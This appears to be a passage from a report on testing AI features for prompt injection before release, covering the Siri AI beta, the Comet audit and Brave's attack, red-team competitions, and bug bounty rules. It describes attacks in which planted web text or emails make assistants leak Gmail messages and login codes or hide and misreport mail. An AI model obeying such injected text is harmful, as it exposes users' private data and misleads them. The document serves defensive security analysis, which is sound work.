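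A second objection is that the public may receive a different product from the one people tested. Siri AI changed during its beta. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported on 7 July that the third developer beta let the assistant draw information from other companies' apps. The only examples so far were the battery levels of electric cars, and one of Lovejoy's colleagues couldn't get that to work with his own car. Someone who tested the assistant thoroughly in June could not have tried hostile text from this source. If a feature gains a new input near the end of a beta, testers may have only a few weeks to test that input.

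Changes continue after release too. In November 2026, two months after Siri AI began to reach the public, Apple was testing new permission settings in the beta of macOS 27.3. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) explains that Apple planned to split one broad setting, which governs both control of the device and access to data, into two, so that users would better understand what they were permitting, including when they gave access to apps with AI agents. This looks like an improvement, but anyone who had studied how people respond to the old setting would need to repeat the study.

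A developer can meet this objection with fairly little effort by treating each new input or action as a separate small release. If the summariser gains the ability to read attachments in its third beta, that ability could go first to a few hundred testers, even though everyone in the beta already has the rest of the feature. The same approach works when the developer switches models or removes a request for confirmation.

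The most serious objection is that a flaw in a beta can harm testers as much as a flaw in a finished product, because their photos, mailboxes and front doors are real. A label such as "research preview" warns them that something may go wrong, but it doesn't reduce the harm if something does. Most testers would also struggle to judge the risk, since they can't work out how likely they are to encounter an attack from a published attack success rate or their own experience.

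Defenders of betas can fairly reply that somebody has to use a new feature first. If Apple had released Siri AI to everyone in June, Rambo might have found the same flaw, but every owner of a suitable Mac would have been exposed until Apple repaired it. Keeping the feature inside the company for longer would have protected the volunteers, but it might also have left the flaw in place until September. The argument is strongest for flaws that the company's own staff are unlikely to find. It is weak for flaws that a competent internal test would have caught, because volunteers then take a risk to do work the company could have done itself.

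Companies can reduce that risk without giving up the beta. They can turn off the most harmful actions at first, so that the summariser can draft replies but not send them. They can also give researchers test accounts with invented mail, so they can attack the feature without endangering anyone. Ordinary testers could use these accounts too, but then the beta would lose the messy, varied mail that made it worth running.

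## How do outside researchers test features they did not build?

Rambo found the flaw in Siri AI by writing an app and watching how the assistant treated it, without inside help from Apple. Independent researchers usually work this way, testing products that anyone can get, without being asked. A company can also hire a security firm to attack a product before launch, or an organiser can hold a competition in which hundreds of people attack the same targets for prize money.

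If the email summariser were the target, the three arrangements would usually differ as follows.

| | Independent probing | Contracted audit | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and logs | Neither, unless they leak | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the organiser discloses |
| Permission | Terms of service, which may forbid the test | The contract | The competition's rules |
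| Legal protection | The company's promises, if any, and the law | Good for the client's own systems | Good within the rules |
| Accounts and data | The researcher's own accounts | Test accounts from the client | Simulated accounts and invented data |
| Decision to publish | The researcher's | Usually needs the client's agreement | The organiser's and sponsors' |

### Testing without an invitation

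Independent researchers may break a contract just by testing an AI feature. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and with lawyers who advise them. They mentioned contract law far more than any other legal risk, including anti-hacking statutes, because studying a system often means breaching its terms of service. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the leading AI companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, so a researcher who jailbreaks a model to assess a danger could lose her account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish good-faith testing.

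Some of the researchers in the interviews had abandoned projects or kept flaws to themselves. One had turned down a stranger's offer of a large sum for a collection of unreported flaws. The interviews covered computer security in general, so they can't show how often such fears stop work on prompt injection. But they do mean that the summariser's developer shouldn't take a lack of reports as a sign that nobody has found a flaw.

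In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith researchers. A company that adopts it exempts these researchers from terms of service that would get in their way, and agrees not to sue or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. Researchers have to design their tests to avoid harming people and use the findings mainly to improve safety or security. Their work may not count as good faith if they take sensitive data unnecessarily or withhold a finding until the company pays.

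The promise binds only the company that makes it, which matters for agents because they can depend on several companies' systems. The summariser's developer may rent its model from one company and read mailboxes hosted by another. It can't authorise a test of either company's systems, so a researcher who sends hostile mail through them has no promise from their owners. She can reduce the risk by attacking only accounts she owns, as Nassi and colleagues did, but Pisaniello and colleagues note that researchers who open accounts under false details may face accusations of fraud. Test accounts issued by the developer would avoid that problem and keep other people's mail out of the test.

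The law partly protects researchers. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue. US copyright law also restricts breaking technical protections. The Copyright Office has indicated that common AI red-teaming techniques may not violate that restriction, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy stresses that this is not an exemption. The British government has included reform of its 1990 hacking law in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the protection offered was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

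### An audit of Comet, and what came after

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read the page on screen, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity commissioned an audit before launch, and the work was under way in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit.

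The auditors began with a threat model, an analysis of what an attacker might want and how the system could let them get it. They divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, which held cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. Then they looked for tools that moved data between the zones, such as those that fetched web pages or controlled the browser. If one tool can open a page in the user's logged-in browser and another can send text to an outside address, an attacker who gets an instruction to the assistant may be able to use both.

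Trail of Bits found four techniques for getting the assistant to obey such instructions and built several working attacks from them. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. One attack stopped working after the auditors made a trivial change to its wording. The audit showed that a web page could make the assistant leak a user's email, but the published account gives no success rates, so it is less informative about how often an attack would have worked.

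The firm's recommendations follow from the map of the system. They include giving the agent only the permissions it needs and assigning separate levels of trust to the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside content. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch."

Comet came out in the summer of 2025. In August, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published an attack on the released browser that looked very similar. They work for Brave, a rival browser maker, and came across the flaw while comparing Comet with their own plans for an AI agent. The user again asked for a summary of a page, but this time the hostile text was in a comment on Reddit, a site the attacker didn't control. The assistant read a login code from the user's Gmail and disclosed it, which allowed the attacker to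 take over her Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix on 27 July, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity notice of public disclosure. The attack appeared to have stopped working by 13 August, and Brave published on 20 August. Later tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. On 1 October Brave found that attacks could also come through text in screenshots that users ask the assistant about, and it sent Perplexity notice of public disclosure the next day, according to PPC Land.

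It would be easy to conclude that the audit failed, but I don't think the evidence supports that reading.

Chaikin and Sahib traced the flaw to Comet passing web page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The auditors had recommended that separation months earlier, so they seem to have identified the right weakness. Public information does not show whether Perplexity blocked the auditors' particular attacks without fixing the cause, or whether a change to the browser between April and July reintroduced the flaw.

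Comet's users could read about Brave's attack 26 days after Brave reported it, but the auditors' account didn't appear until February 2026, about ten months after the audit. People who installed Comet at launch therefore couldn't have known how easily its assistant had exposed a mailbox during the audit. Independent publication can also help attackers. Brave mistakenly believed the flaw was closed when it published, so for a time attackers could read about a method that still partly worked.

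### Three competitions

In a competition, attackers target a simulation instead of the live product, which resolves most questions about permission and private data. The organiser then has to decide how much to tell them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants attacked agents that had simulated tools, without knowing which of 22 models was behind each one. Some of the models were unreleased, so their developers could see them tested before launch. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart ruled on appeals. In many scenarios the participant played the user, so those attacks were direct injections or jailbreaks. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The two kinds were not always aimed at the same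 tasks, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap.

Microsoft's competition is the closest match to the email summariser. Participants wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read and send mail (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). An entry succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email without the defences flagging it, and then sent a specified message. At the hardest level, that message had to include a confidential figure from another email. Participants knew how the defences worked but couldn't see the system prompt or the assistant's output, much like a real stranger writing to the summariser's users. After the first phase, Microsoft strengthened the defences, blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks and ran a second phase.

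*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the third competition, the late 2025 contest against 13 leading models that CAISI also described. Attacks had to stay hidden as well as cause harm. In one scenario, attackers had to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attackers had advantages that real attackers would rarely have. They could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and Gray Swan asked the companies to switch off any separate filters.

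| | Gray Swan and UK institute | LLMail-Inject | Indirect injection contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | About 3,000 distinct emails | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 2 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 64 combinations of task, model and defence | 41 |
| Added defences | None | Several | None |

The 461,640 attempts in Microsoft's competition contained 208,095 different texts. About 29,000 of these texts made the assistant send the message, but only about a tenth of those also got past the defences. The competition could therefore compare defences in a way the other two couldn't. Classifiers that looked for suspicious text caught only 60–68% of attacks, while a language model acting as judge caught 99.4%.

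Newer contests test systems closer to finished products. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored one in October with $300,000 in prizes. It targeted production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent in a real product, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without their usual guardrails, for vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. These participants see more than the public does but can't freely publish what they find.

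### Attacks that work on more than one model

Attacks transfer when they work on a model other than the one they were written for. This matters before a release because someone can collect attacks that work on today's models and try them on a new product as soon as it appears.

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, but not equally in both directions. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and reran them on all the contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Some of this transfer may reflect participants reusing a successful attack on several models, but that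 wouldn't explain why it depended so strongly on which model an attack had first worked on.

New models can still be vulnerable. The attacks from the 2025 challenge also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had taken part. But a newer model can be much more resistant than its predecessor. When attacks from the later contest were rerun, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been a target, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

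Attacks written for one task can also work on others. When Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted their email attacks, 37% worked on a simple coding agent and 28–45% on file-management tasks. They also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the competition, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and only 10 against GPT-5.2. A developer who chooses a cheaper model for the summariser may therefore make it much more vulnerable.

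For a product not yet released, the best attacks to borrow are ones that have worked against a very resistant model. If the summariser's model behaved like the least affected of the other models in the contest, about 19 of the 44 Opus attacks would work on it. If all 44 failed, that would be encouraging, but by the rule for clean results it would only rule out success rates above about 7% for attacks of that kind.

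Most developers can't get those attacks. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and gives the full set to the British and American government institutes. The public gets 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because none of them worked on any closed model in the contest. A developer who rents one of those closed models therefore learns almost nothing from passing all 95. Microsoft, by contrast, released its whole dataset. Small firms can use it, but so can attackers. Companies may also have trained newer models on it, in which case a good score could partly reflect familiarity with the attacks.

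### What outsiders add, and what they can't see

Outside testing brings in people a company would never have thought to hire. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, each of the four most widely effective families of attack came from a single participant. A competition that turns up few successful attacks is therefore hard to interpret, since the right person may not have entered. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

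Automation has also reduced the value of having many testers, since a large company with tools such as GPT-Red may no longer need a crowd to vary the wording of attacks. Outsiders' more lasting advantage is that they choose their own targets and can contradict the company in public. Perplexity's own staff could have retested the first fix as Brave did, but users would probably not have heard the result. Outside work can also influence other products. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, though he is describing the influence of his own work.

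Without inside access, researchers often can't tell why an attack worked or failed. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* describes tests of Comet in which the same hostile text got different responses from one conversation to the next. The testers suspected the assistant's memory or stored copies of earlier answers, and wondered whether free users got a smaller model. An engineer with the logs could probably have answered these questions in minutes.

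Repairs are hard to verify for the same reason, as with Microsoft's fix for Copilot's memory. A filter that recognises only the researcher's example looks like a thorough repair until someone finds a variation that works, as Brave did after publishing. Outsiders also cannot count the users attackers reached before the repair, because that evidence is in the company's records.

Developers can provide some of this information without revealing the system prompt. Participants in Microsoft's competition could see whether the assistant had retrieved each email, whether a defence had caught it and whether it had triggered the tool. The summariser's developer could give researchers test accounts that show the same three results and the version of the model that produced them. Researchers could then tell whether the model had resisted an attack or a filter had happened to catch it, and whether the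 developer had changed the model during the test.

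## What do bug bounty programmes pay for, and what do they find?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. It covers a real product and can stay open for years, whereas competitions with prizes usually last a few weeks and use simulations. Google opened its first bounty programme in 2010 and had paid out $81.6 million by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Companies designed these programmes for conventional software, where a flaw usually behaves the same way every time.

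### From a report to a payment

Suppose the email summariser's developer opens a bounty, and a researcher finds that a planted email can make the feature forward private mail to a stranger. She checks the scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for, then submits the steps she used. The company's staff triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real and new and deciding who should fix it. This requires them to reproduce the flaw, or make it happen again themselves. They then rate its severity, and the rating largely determines the payment.

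The reward can depend on the quality of the report as well as the severity of the flaw. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $30,000 for a well-documented report of the most severe kind of code injection and $10,000 for a poorly documented one. Apple rewards only the first complete report of an issue, so a researcher who sends a vague report can lose the money to someone who later sends a complete one.

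Apple usually decides on a reward after it has fixed the flaw, and it resolves most reports within 90 days. A researcher who publishes before the fix gets nothing. Google also requires researchers to give it time to fix flaws, but *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) sums up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Under both programmes, researchers do the work before they know whether they will be paid, and Apple's *Terms and Conditions* leave every award to the company's discretion.

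### Why injection reports are hard to judge

Brown and Jaycox, who work for Google, explain that reports are harder to triage because a model's output varies. When a reviewer tries an attack and it fails, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. Even with a clear video, Google hasn't always been able to reproduce a report, because closely related models respond differently and a flaw can disappear and return as the company tunes a model.

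Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation ID, which should help its staff find the exchange. The exchange can show that a hijacking happened once, but not how often it would happen again.

Bug bounty programmes reward the first person to report a flaw, so reviewers must also decide whether two reports describe the same one. This is easy when both identify the same faulty line of code, but two differently worded emails that hijack the same summariser might count as one flaw or two. Brown and Jaycox gave the difficulty of identifying duplicates as one reason for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's programme, along with the possibility that any model has infinitely many jailbreaks. The problem is milder for injections because reviewers can at least compare the input each attack came through and the harm it did.

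Many successful injections do no harm. When Zhou got Apple's Rewrite tool to answer questions, for example, he was the only target. A company that paid for every such result would soon be paying for thousands of odd replies, so the main programmes pay for injections with harmful consequences instead, though they differ on which consequences qualify.

### What each company accepts

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March to run alongside its older programme for conventional security flaws. The new programme covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, such as the one in OpenAI's browser, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak, such as those that extract dangerous biological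 information.

Google's rules seem to contradict themselves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope for the AI programme Google opened in October 2025. But *Google*, an article on the German technology site heise, lists injections among the qualifying flaws if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account or a connected product.

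Both descriptions make sense because Google sorts reports by result. If an injection only changes what Gemini writes, Google treats it as a content issue and wants it reported through the product's feedback button. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the button also records the model version and context, which engineers need to diagnose the problem. If the injection changes the victim's data or sends it elsewhere, Google may pay for that result, whatever technique produced it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives the same interpretation of the rules, with prompt injection as an example of how a rewarded "rogue action" might start.

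Google (2023) already tied rewards for AI flaws to the severity of the attack and the kind of product affected. Google's top category now covers attacks that change the state of a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact" (quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*). heise gives the example of a doctored calendar entry that opens someone's smart shutters, which is very close to what Nassi and colleagues had demonstrated that summer. SecurityWeek also lists lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which seems to include planting a false note in an assistant's memory.

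In its most important products, including Gemini and Gmail, Google pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker change a victim's account and up to $15,000 for flaws that let one steal sensitive data. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000.

Microsoft excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and it doesn't usually pay for system prompt leaks. It may also reject reports of any type of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Every large AI company is looking for a general defence against injection, so Microsoft could refuse many injection reports under that clause.

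Microsoft has also changed what it pays for "inference manipulation", the category that seems closest to prompt injection. The maximum award has fallen from $30,000 in late 2024 to $8,000. The minimum has fallen from $4,000 to $250, because Microsoft has started to reward flaws of moderate severity. A researcher who reports a serious injection may still earn more than $8,000 if it leads to something in a better-paid category, because Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a report qualifies. Improper access to data or functions, for example, can bring $20,000.

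These terms apply to the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant in which Aim Security found EchoLeak, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only participants in a live hacking event could claim from it. At a similar event in 2025, Microsoft listed prompt injection among the categories that earned a bonus. Other researchers may still be rewarded. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, so an injection flaw found in the office version in April would have come under more general rules.

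Adobe's "AI Bonus Tier" pays up to $15,000 for critical flaws in listed AI features, and Adobe names prompt injection as one of the attacks it wants researchers to try. The list includes newly released features and a photo-editing function that Adobe still labels a tech preview, so outsiders can earn money by testing that function at an early stage.

Apple's beta bonus is the most clearly tied to testing before release. Apple may pay 50% extra for a flaw that is unique to new features or new code in a developer or public beta, if the researcher reports it before the beta ends. The bonus covers old flaws that Apple has accidentally reintroduced, but not flaws that were already in the released version. Rambo's report on Siri AI, which he sent six weeks before the public release, appears to meet these terms.

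The bonus makes sense because testing a beta is a gamble. Apple may rewrite a feature before the researcher has finished with it, and her flaw may vanish without anyone having reported it. An extra 50%, which would turn a $10,000 reward into $15,000, makes up for some of that risk. (The multimillion-dollar sums in Apple's announcements are for attacks comparable to the most advanced spyware.)

### One hijacking under five sets of rules

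Suppose the researcher's email makes an assistant forward a private message to her in 4 of 10 tries. The table shows how each company would probably respond to her report if it had made the assistant and included it in its programme.

| Programme | Probable outcome | Highest relevant reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Misses the 50% threshold | None given in the announcement |
| Google, AI programme | Qualifies as theft of sensitive data | $15,000 before bonuses |
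| Microsoft, Copilot | Qualifies if staff can reproduce it | $8,000 as inference manipulation, or $12,000 as information disclosure |
| Adobe, AI Bonus Tier | Qualifies if Adobe rates it critical | $15,000 |
| Apple | Depends on whether 4 in 10 is "reliable" | Set case by case, plus 50% for a new beta feature |

Microsoft's staff would have little trouble reproducing an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, since five tries would produce at least one success 92% of the time. Apple asks for a "reliable way to reproduce the issue" but gives no minimum success rate, so a researcher can't know in advance whether her attack is reliable enough.

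OpenAI's 50% threshold is usefully specific, but its announcement doesn't specify a number of tries, and 10 are too few to apply the threshold fairly. If an attack succeeds in 4 of 10 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 17% to 69%. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would still succeed at least five times in 37% of such tests. A researcher who ran three sets of 10 tries with the same attack and submitted only the best would have about a 75% chance of meeting the threshold. With 100 tries, the attack would have less than a 3% chance of reaching 50 successes.

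An attack that succeeds 40% of the time is also dangerous, since an attacker who mailed it to 1,000 users would steal about 400 messages. For users, it is not meaningfully different from an attack that works half the time.

The best argument for a success-rate threshold is that fixes for rarely successful attacks are hard to verify. If an attack worked half the time before a fix and then fails ten times in a row, engineers can be fairly confident that the fix worked, because ten straight failures would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 cases. If the attack worked only 1% of the time, ten failures are almost no evidence that the fix worked. This justifies excluding very rare successes, but it hardly justifies excluding the attack that worked 40% of the time, which would fail ten times in a row by luck in only 0.6% of cases.

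The summariser's developer could avoid the problem by running the attack in each credible report 50 times on its own test accounts. An attack that works 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could then base the reward on the harm and the success rate it measured, instead of relying on the researcher's count.

Now suppose the email makes the summary describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine. Nothing leaves the mailbox and the assistant takes no action, so the report would fit poorly in OpenAI's category of hijacked agents. Google might well call it a content issue. Microsoft's terms for the office version of Copilot list inaccurate content among the things that typically earn no reward. The bounties therefore give researchers little reason to look for misreporting, even though a user who pays the invoice loses money. The models that McCauley and colleagues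 tested resisted misreporting less than half the time.

### What Google has paid for

In its first year of accepting bug bounty reports on generative AI, Google received more than 140 and paid over $50,000. Brown and Jaycox say that about one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same share as in Google's other bounty programmes. That is about two dozen changes in a year, across all of Google's generative AI products and all types of flaw.

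By October 2025 the total had passed $430,000, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced. Most of that probably came from a single event rather than steady growth in the public programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* (VRP stands for Vulnerability Reward Program) describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, where researchers attacked Google's AI products, filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That sum and the first year's $50,000 come to more than $430,000, so Google may have counted some of the money differently.

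The event paid around $5,700 per report filed, compared with about $360 in the first year. Invited experts probably wrote better reports, and by 2025 Google's assistants could do more, which gave attackers more to steal or break. Google may also have set higher rewards for the event. For a developer with a small budget, paying ten good researchers to spend a week on a beta may well be a better use of money than a permanent bounty programme open to everyone.

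Google has since put its total payments for AI flaws at $890,000, of which $350,000 came from the dedicated AI programme, according to TechRadar. Even if Google paid all but the first $50,000 in 2025, AI flaws accounted for only about 5% of the $17.1 million it spent on bounties that year. None of these figures separates prompt injection from other flaws in AI products.

### HackerOne's 540%

The most widely repeated figure for prompt injection alone comes from HackerOne (2025), which announced that valid reports had risen by 540% in a year. That is 6.4 times the earlier number, but the rise could have been from 5 to 32 or from 500 to 3,200, and a developer would draw very different conclusions from the two. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counts 84,900 valid reports of all kinds for the year to June 2025 but gives injection only as a percentage.

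Much of the increase probably came from there being more places to look. The number of programmes that covered AI rose by 270% to 1,121, so it was 3.7 times as high as before. Dividing 6.4 by 3.7 gives about 1.7, which means that injection reports per programme rose by roughly 70%. That is still a large increase, but far less dramatic than 540%. All valid AI reports together rose by 210%, more slowly than the number of programmes, so AI reports per programme actually fell by about 16%. (These are rough figures, because HackerOne's full report also counts a programme if it received a valid AI report without listing AI in its scope.)

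HackerOne also sorted the reports by OWASP's categories, and OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include many jailbreaks. Some of the 540% increase may therefore come from reports of users attacking their own sessions, which OpenAI and Microsoft wouldn't reward.

HackerOne earns its money from bounties and security tests, so it benefits when companies worry about prompt injection. Singh and Bozdemir's *From Guardrails to Proof* cites the 540% increase at the start of a post that introduces the company's new injection-testing service. HackerOne has the data, and there's no sign that it invented the increase. But it chose which figures to publish, and it gave the percentage without the starting number, which makes the figure less useful for security planning than for advertising.

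The surge may have slowed the following year. HackerOne (2026) says that valid AI reports grew by 222% over two years, while its earlier report put growth in the first of those years at 210%. If HackerOne counted the same way both times, the second year added only about 4%. The company now highlights leaks of system prompts, up 557% over the two years, which Microsoft does not normally pay for.

### Too many reports

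Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had complained in March about reports of invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google has promised an update in early 2027. The pause doesn't affect its separate programme for Gemini and other AI products.

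Apple may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if she repeatedly submits ineligible ones, including unchecked AI discoveries. After more than two such pauses, it may exclude her permanently. It has also limited how many reports one researcher can have open at once, according to the security firm Bynario. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* describes how Bynario reached the limit after submitting more than 50 bugs in three weeks, and so couldn't report a serious flaw in the Mac's screen-sharing software. Apple eventually contacted the firm and fixed the flaw on 27 July 2026.

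A suspension depends on the quality of someone's earlier reports, while a cap treats a careful researcher with 50 real findings the same as someone who has sent in 50 made-up ones. Only Bynario's account is public, and Apple may have had good reason to think that even honest researchers were sending more reports than its engineers could read. But a cap on open reports also makes a researcher's access depend on how quickly the company closes her old ones.

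More reports also mean more real flaws. HackerOne announced in April 2026 that submissions had grown by 76% in a year, while the share it confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. At those rates, a company that used to receive 100 reports would now receive 176, with 44 real flaws instead of 25 and 132 other reports to read instead of 75. HackerOne was advertising a validation service at the time, but its figures suggest that a company that closed its bounty would miss a growing number of real flaws. Even among reports from autonomous testing agents, 49% were valid, according to HackerOne's 2025 report, though these agents did best at simple, familiar web flaws.

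Injection reports are probably harder to screen than most. A language model can easily write a fake transcript of a hijacking. Reviewers can dismiss an invented crash after the steps fail a few times, but a few failures don't rule out a genuine injection. Each false report can therefore take longer to review, which helps explain why OpenAI would want a threshold as high as 50%.

Companies have started to ask for better proof rather than longer explanations. When Google changed its Android and Chrome bounties in 2026, it said it preferred concise reports with a working demonstration, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. For some types of flaw, Apple hides a marker called a Target Flag in its software. A researcher who obtains the flag shows that she got past the protection around it, and Apple can approve her reward before it has a fix.

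The email summariser's developer could borrow this idea by putting a different invented secret in each researcher's test account and having the server record whenever that secret left the mailbox. A fabricated transcript would then be worthless, and the server would also count the failed tries. This wouldn't work for the fraudulent invoice, because nothing leaves the mailbox in that case.

### The missing counts

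The figures from Google and HackerOne don't show how many injection flaws outsiders found before a feature's general release. Both sets of figures combine betas with finished products, and Google's also combine injection with every other AI flaw. Apple pays extra for flaws found in betas but doesn't state in its guidelines how many of these bonuses it has paid. A developer deciding whether to open a bounty during a public beta can therefore compare rules and payments, but has almost no evidence of what outsiders would find.

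The total number of reports wouldn't settle the question either, because it also depends on how many capable people looked for flaws. A company would need to publish how many researchers took part, which version they tested and which inputs their attacks used. It would also need to explain how it decided whether two attacks exploited the same flaw, since counting similar attacks as separate flaws could double the total.

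Duplicates, which companies normally don't pay for, could help here. Suppose two groups of researchers test the same beta version without sharing notes. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 5 of the flaws are the same. The first group found a third of what the second group found, so a reasonable guess is that it found a third of all the flaws there are:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

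Together the groups found 30 different flaws, which would leave about 30 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones. Even so, a company with an estimate of 30 remaining flaws would be better able to decide about a release than one that knew only how much it had paid.

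## When is a feature released with injection flaws still open?

A company that estimated 30 undiscovered flaws in its beta would still have to decide whether to release the feature. If it waited until the estimate reached zero, it would probably never release anything that reads text written by outsiders, because testing can't show that every flaw is gone.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Apple did when it corrected Siri AI's permission check, but he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He therefore advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to treat the risk that remains as residual risk. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he concludes,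 it may be a poor use for a language model.

He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins followed before safer defaults spread. Prompt injection may go worse, since those websites' owners had a complete fix available and only needed to adopt it.

OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025. It said that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expected to work on the problem for years. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if customers accept some risk as normal, but the British agency doesn't sell them and reached much the same conclusion. OpenAI's results have since improved, but some attacks still succeeded in its September 2026 tests.

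The same good test result can therefore justify releasing one version of a feature but not another. Even if the email summariser resisted 3,000 attacks in a row, a mass mailing could still hijack it for some users. That might be tolerable if the feature can only summarise, but not if it can also send mail.

### The choices at release

A company that knows some attacks will succeed can still choose how much harm those attacks can do and who bears the risk. It can combine several of the measures below.

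| Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Delay the feature | The feature's benefits in the meantime, and whatever outside testers would have found |
| Remove an ability | Every task that needs the ability |
| Narrow the permissions | Tasks that need wider access, and some convenience |
| Require confirmation | Speed, and users' attention as the requests add up |
| Leave it off by default | Users who would have benefited but never change the setting |
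| Release with a warning | Little of the feature, but users bear more of the risk |

### Apple's delay and the limits on Siri AI

In 2025 Apple announced that the more personal version of Siri would take longer than it had thought, and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". Its statement did not mention security. Willison wrote in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that he had "a hunch" security was part of the reason, because the assistant would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers.

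iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) reports that the assistant reached the public in September 2026, still labelled a beta. Rambo still found a serious flaw that summer, whatever Apple did with the extra time. Extra time improves security only if the company uses it to find flaws or change the design.

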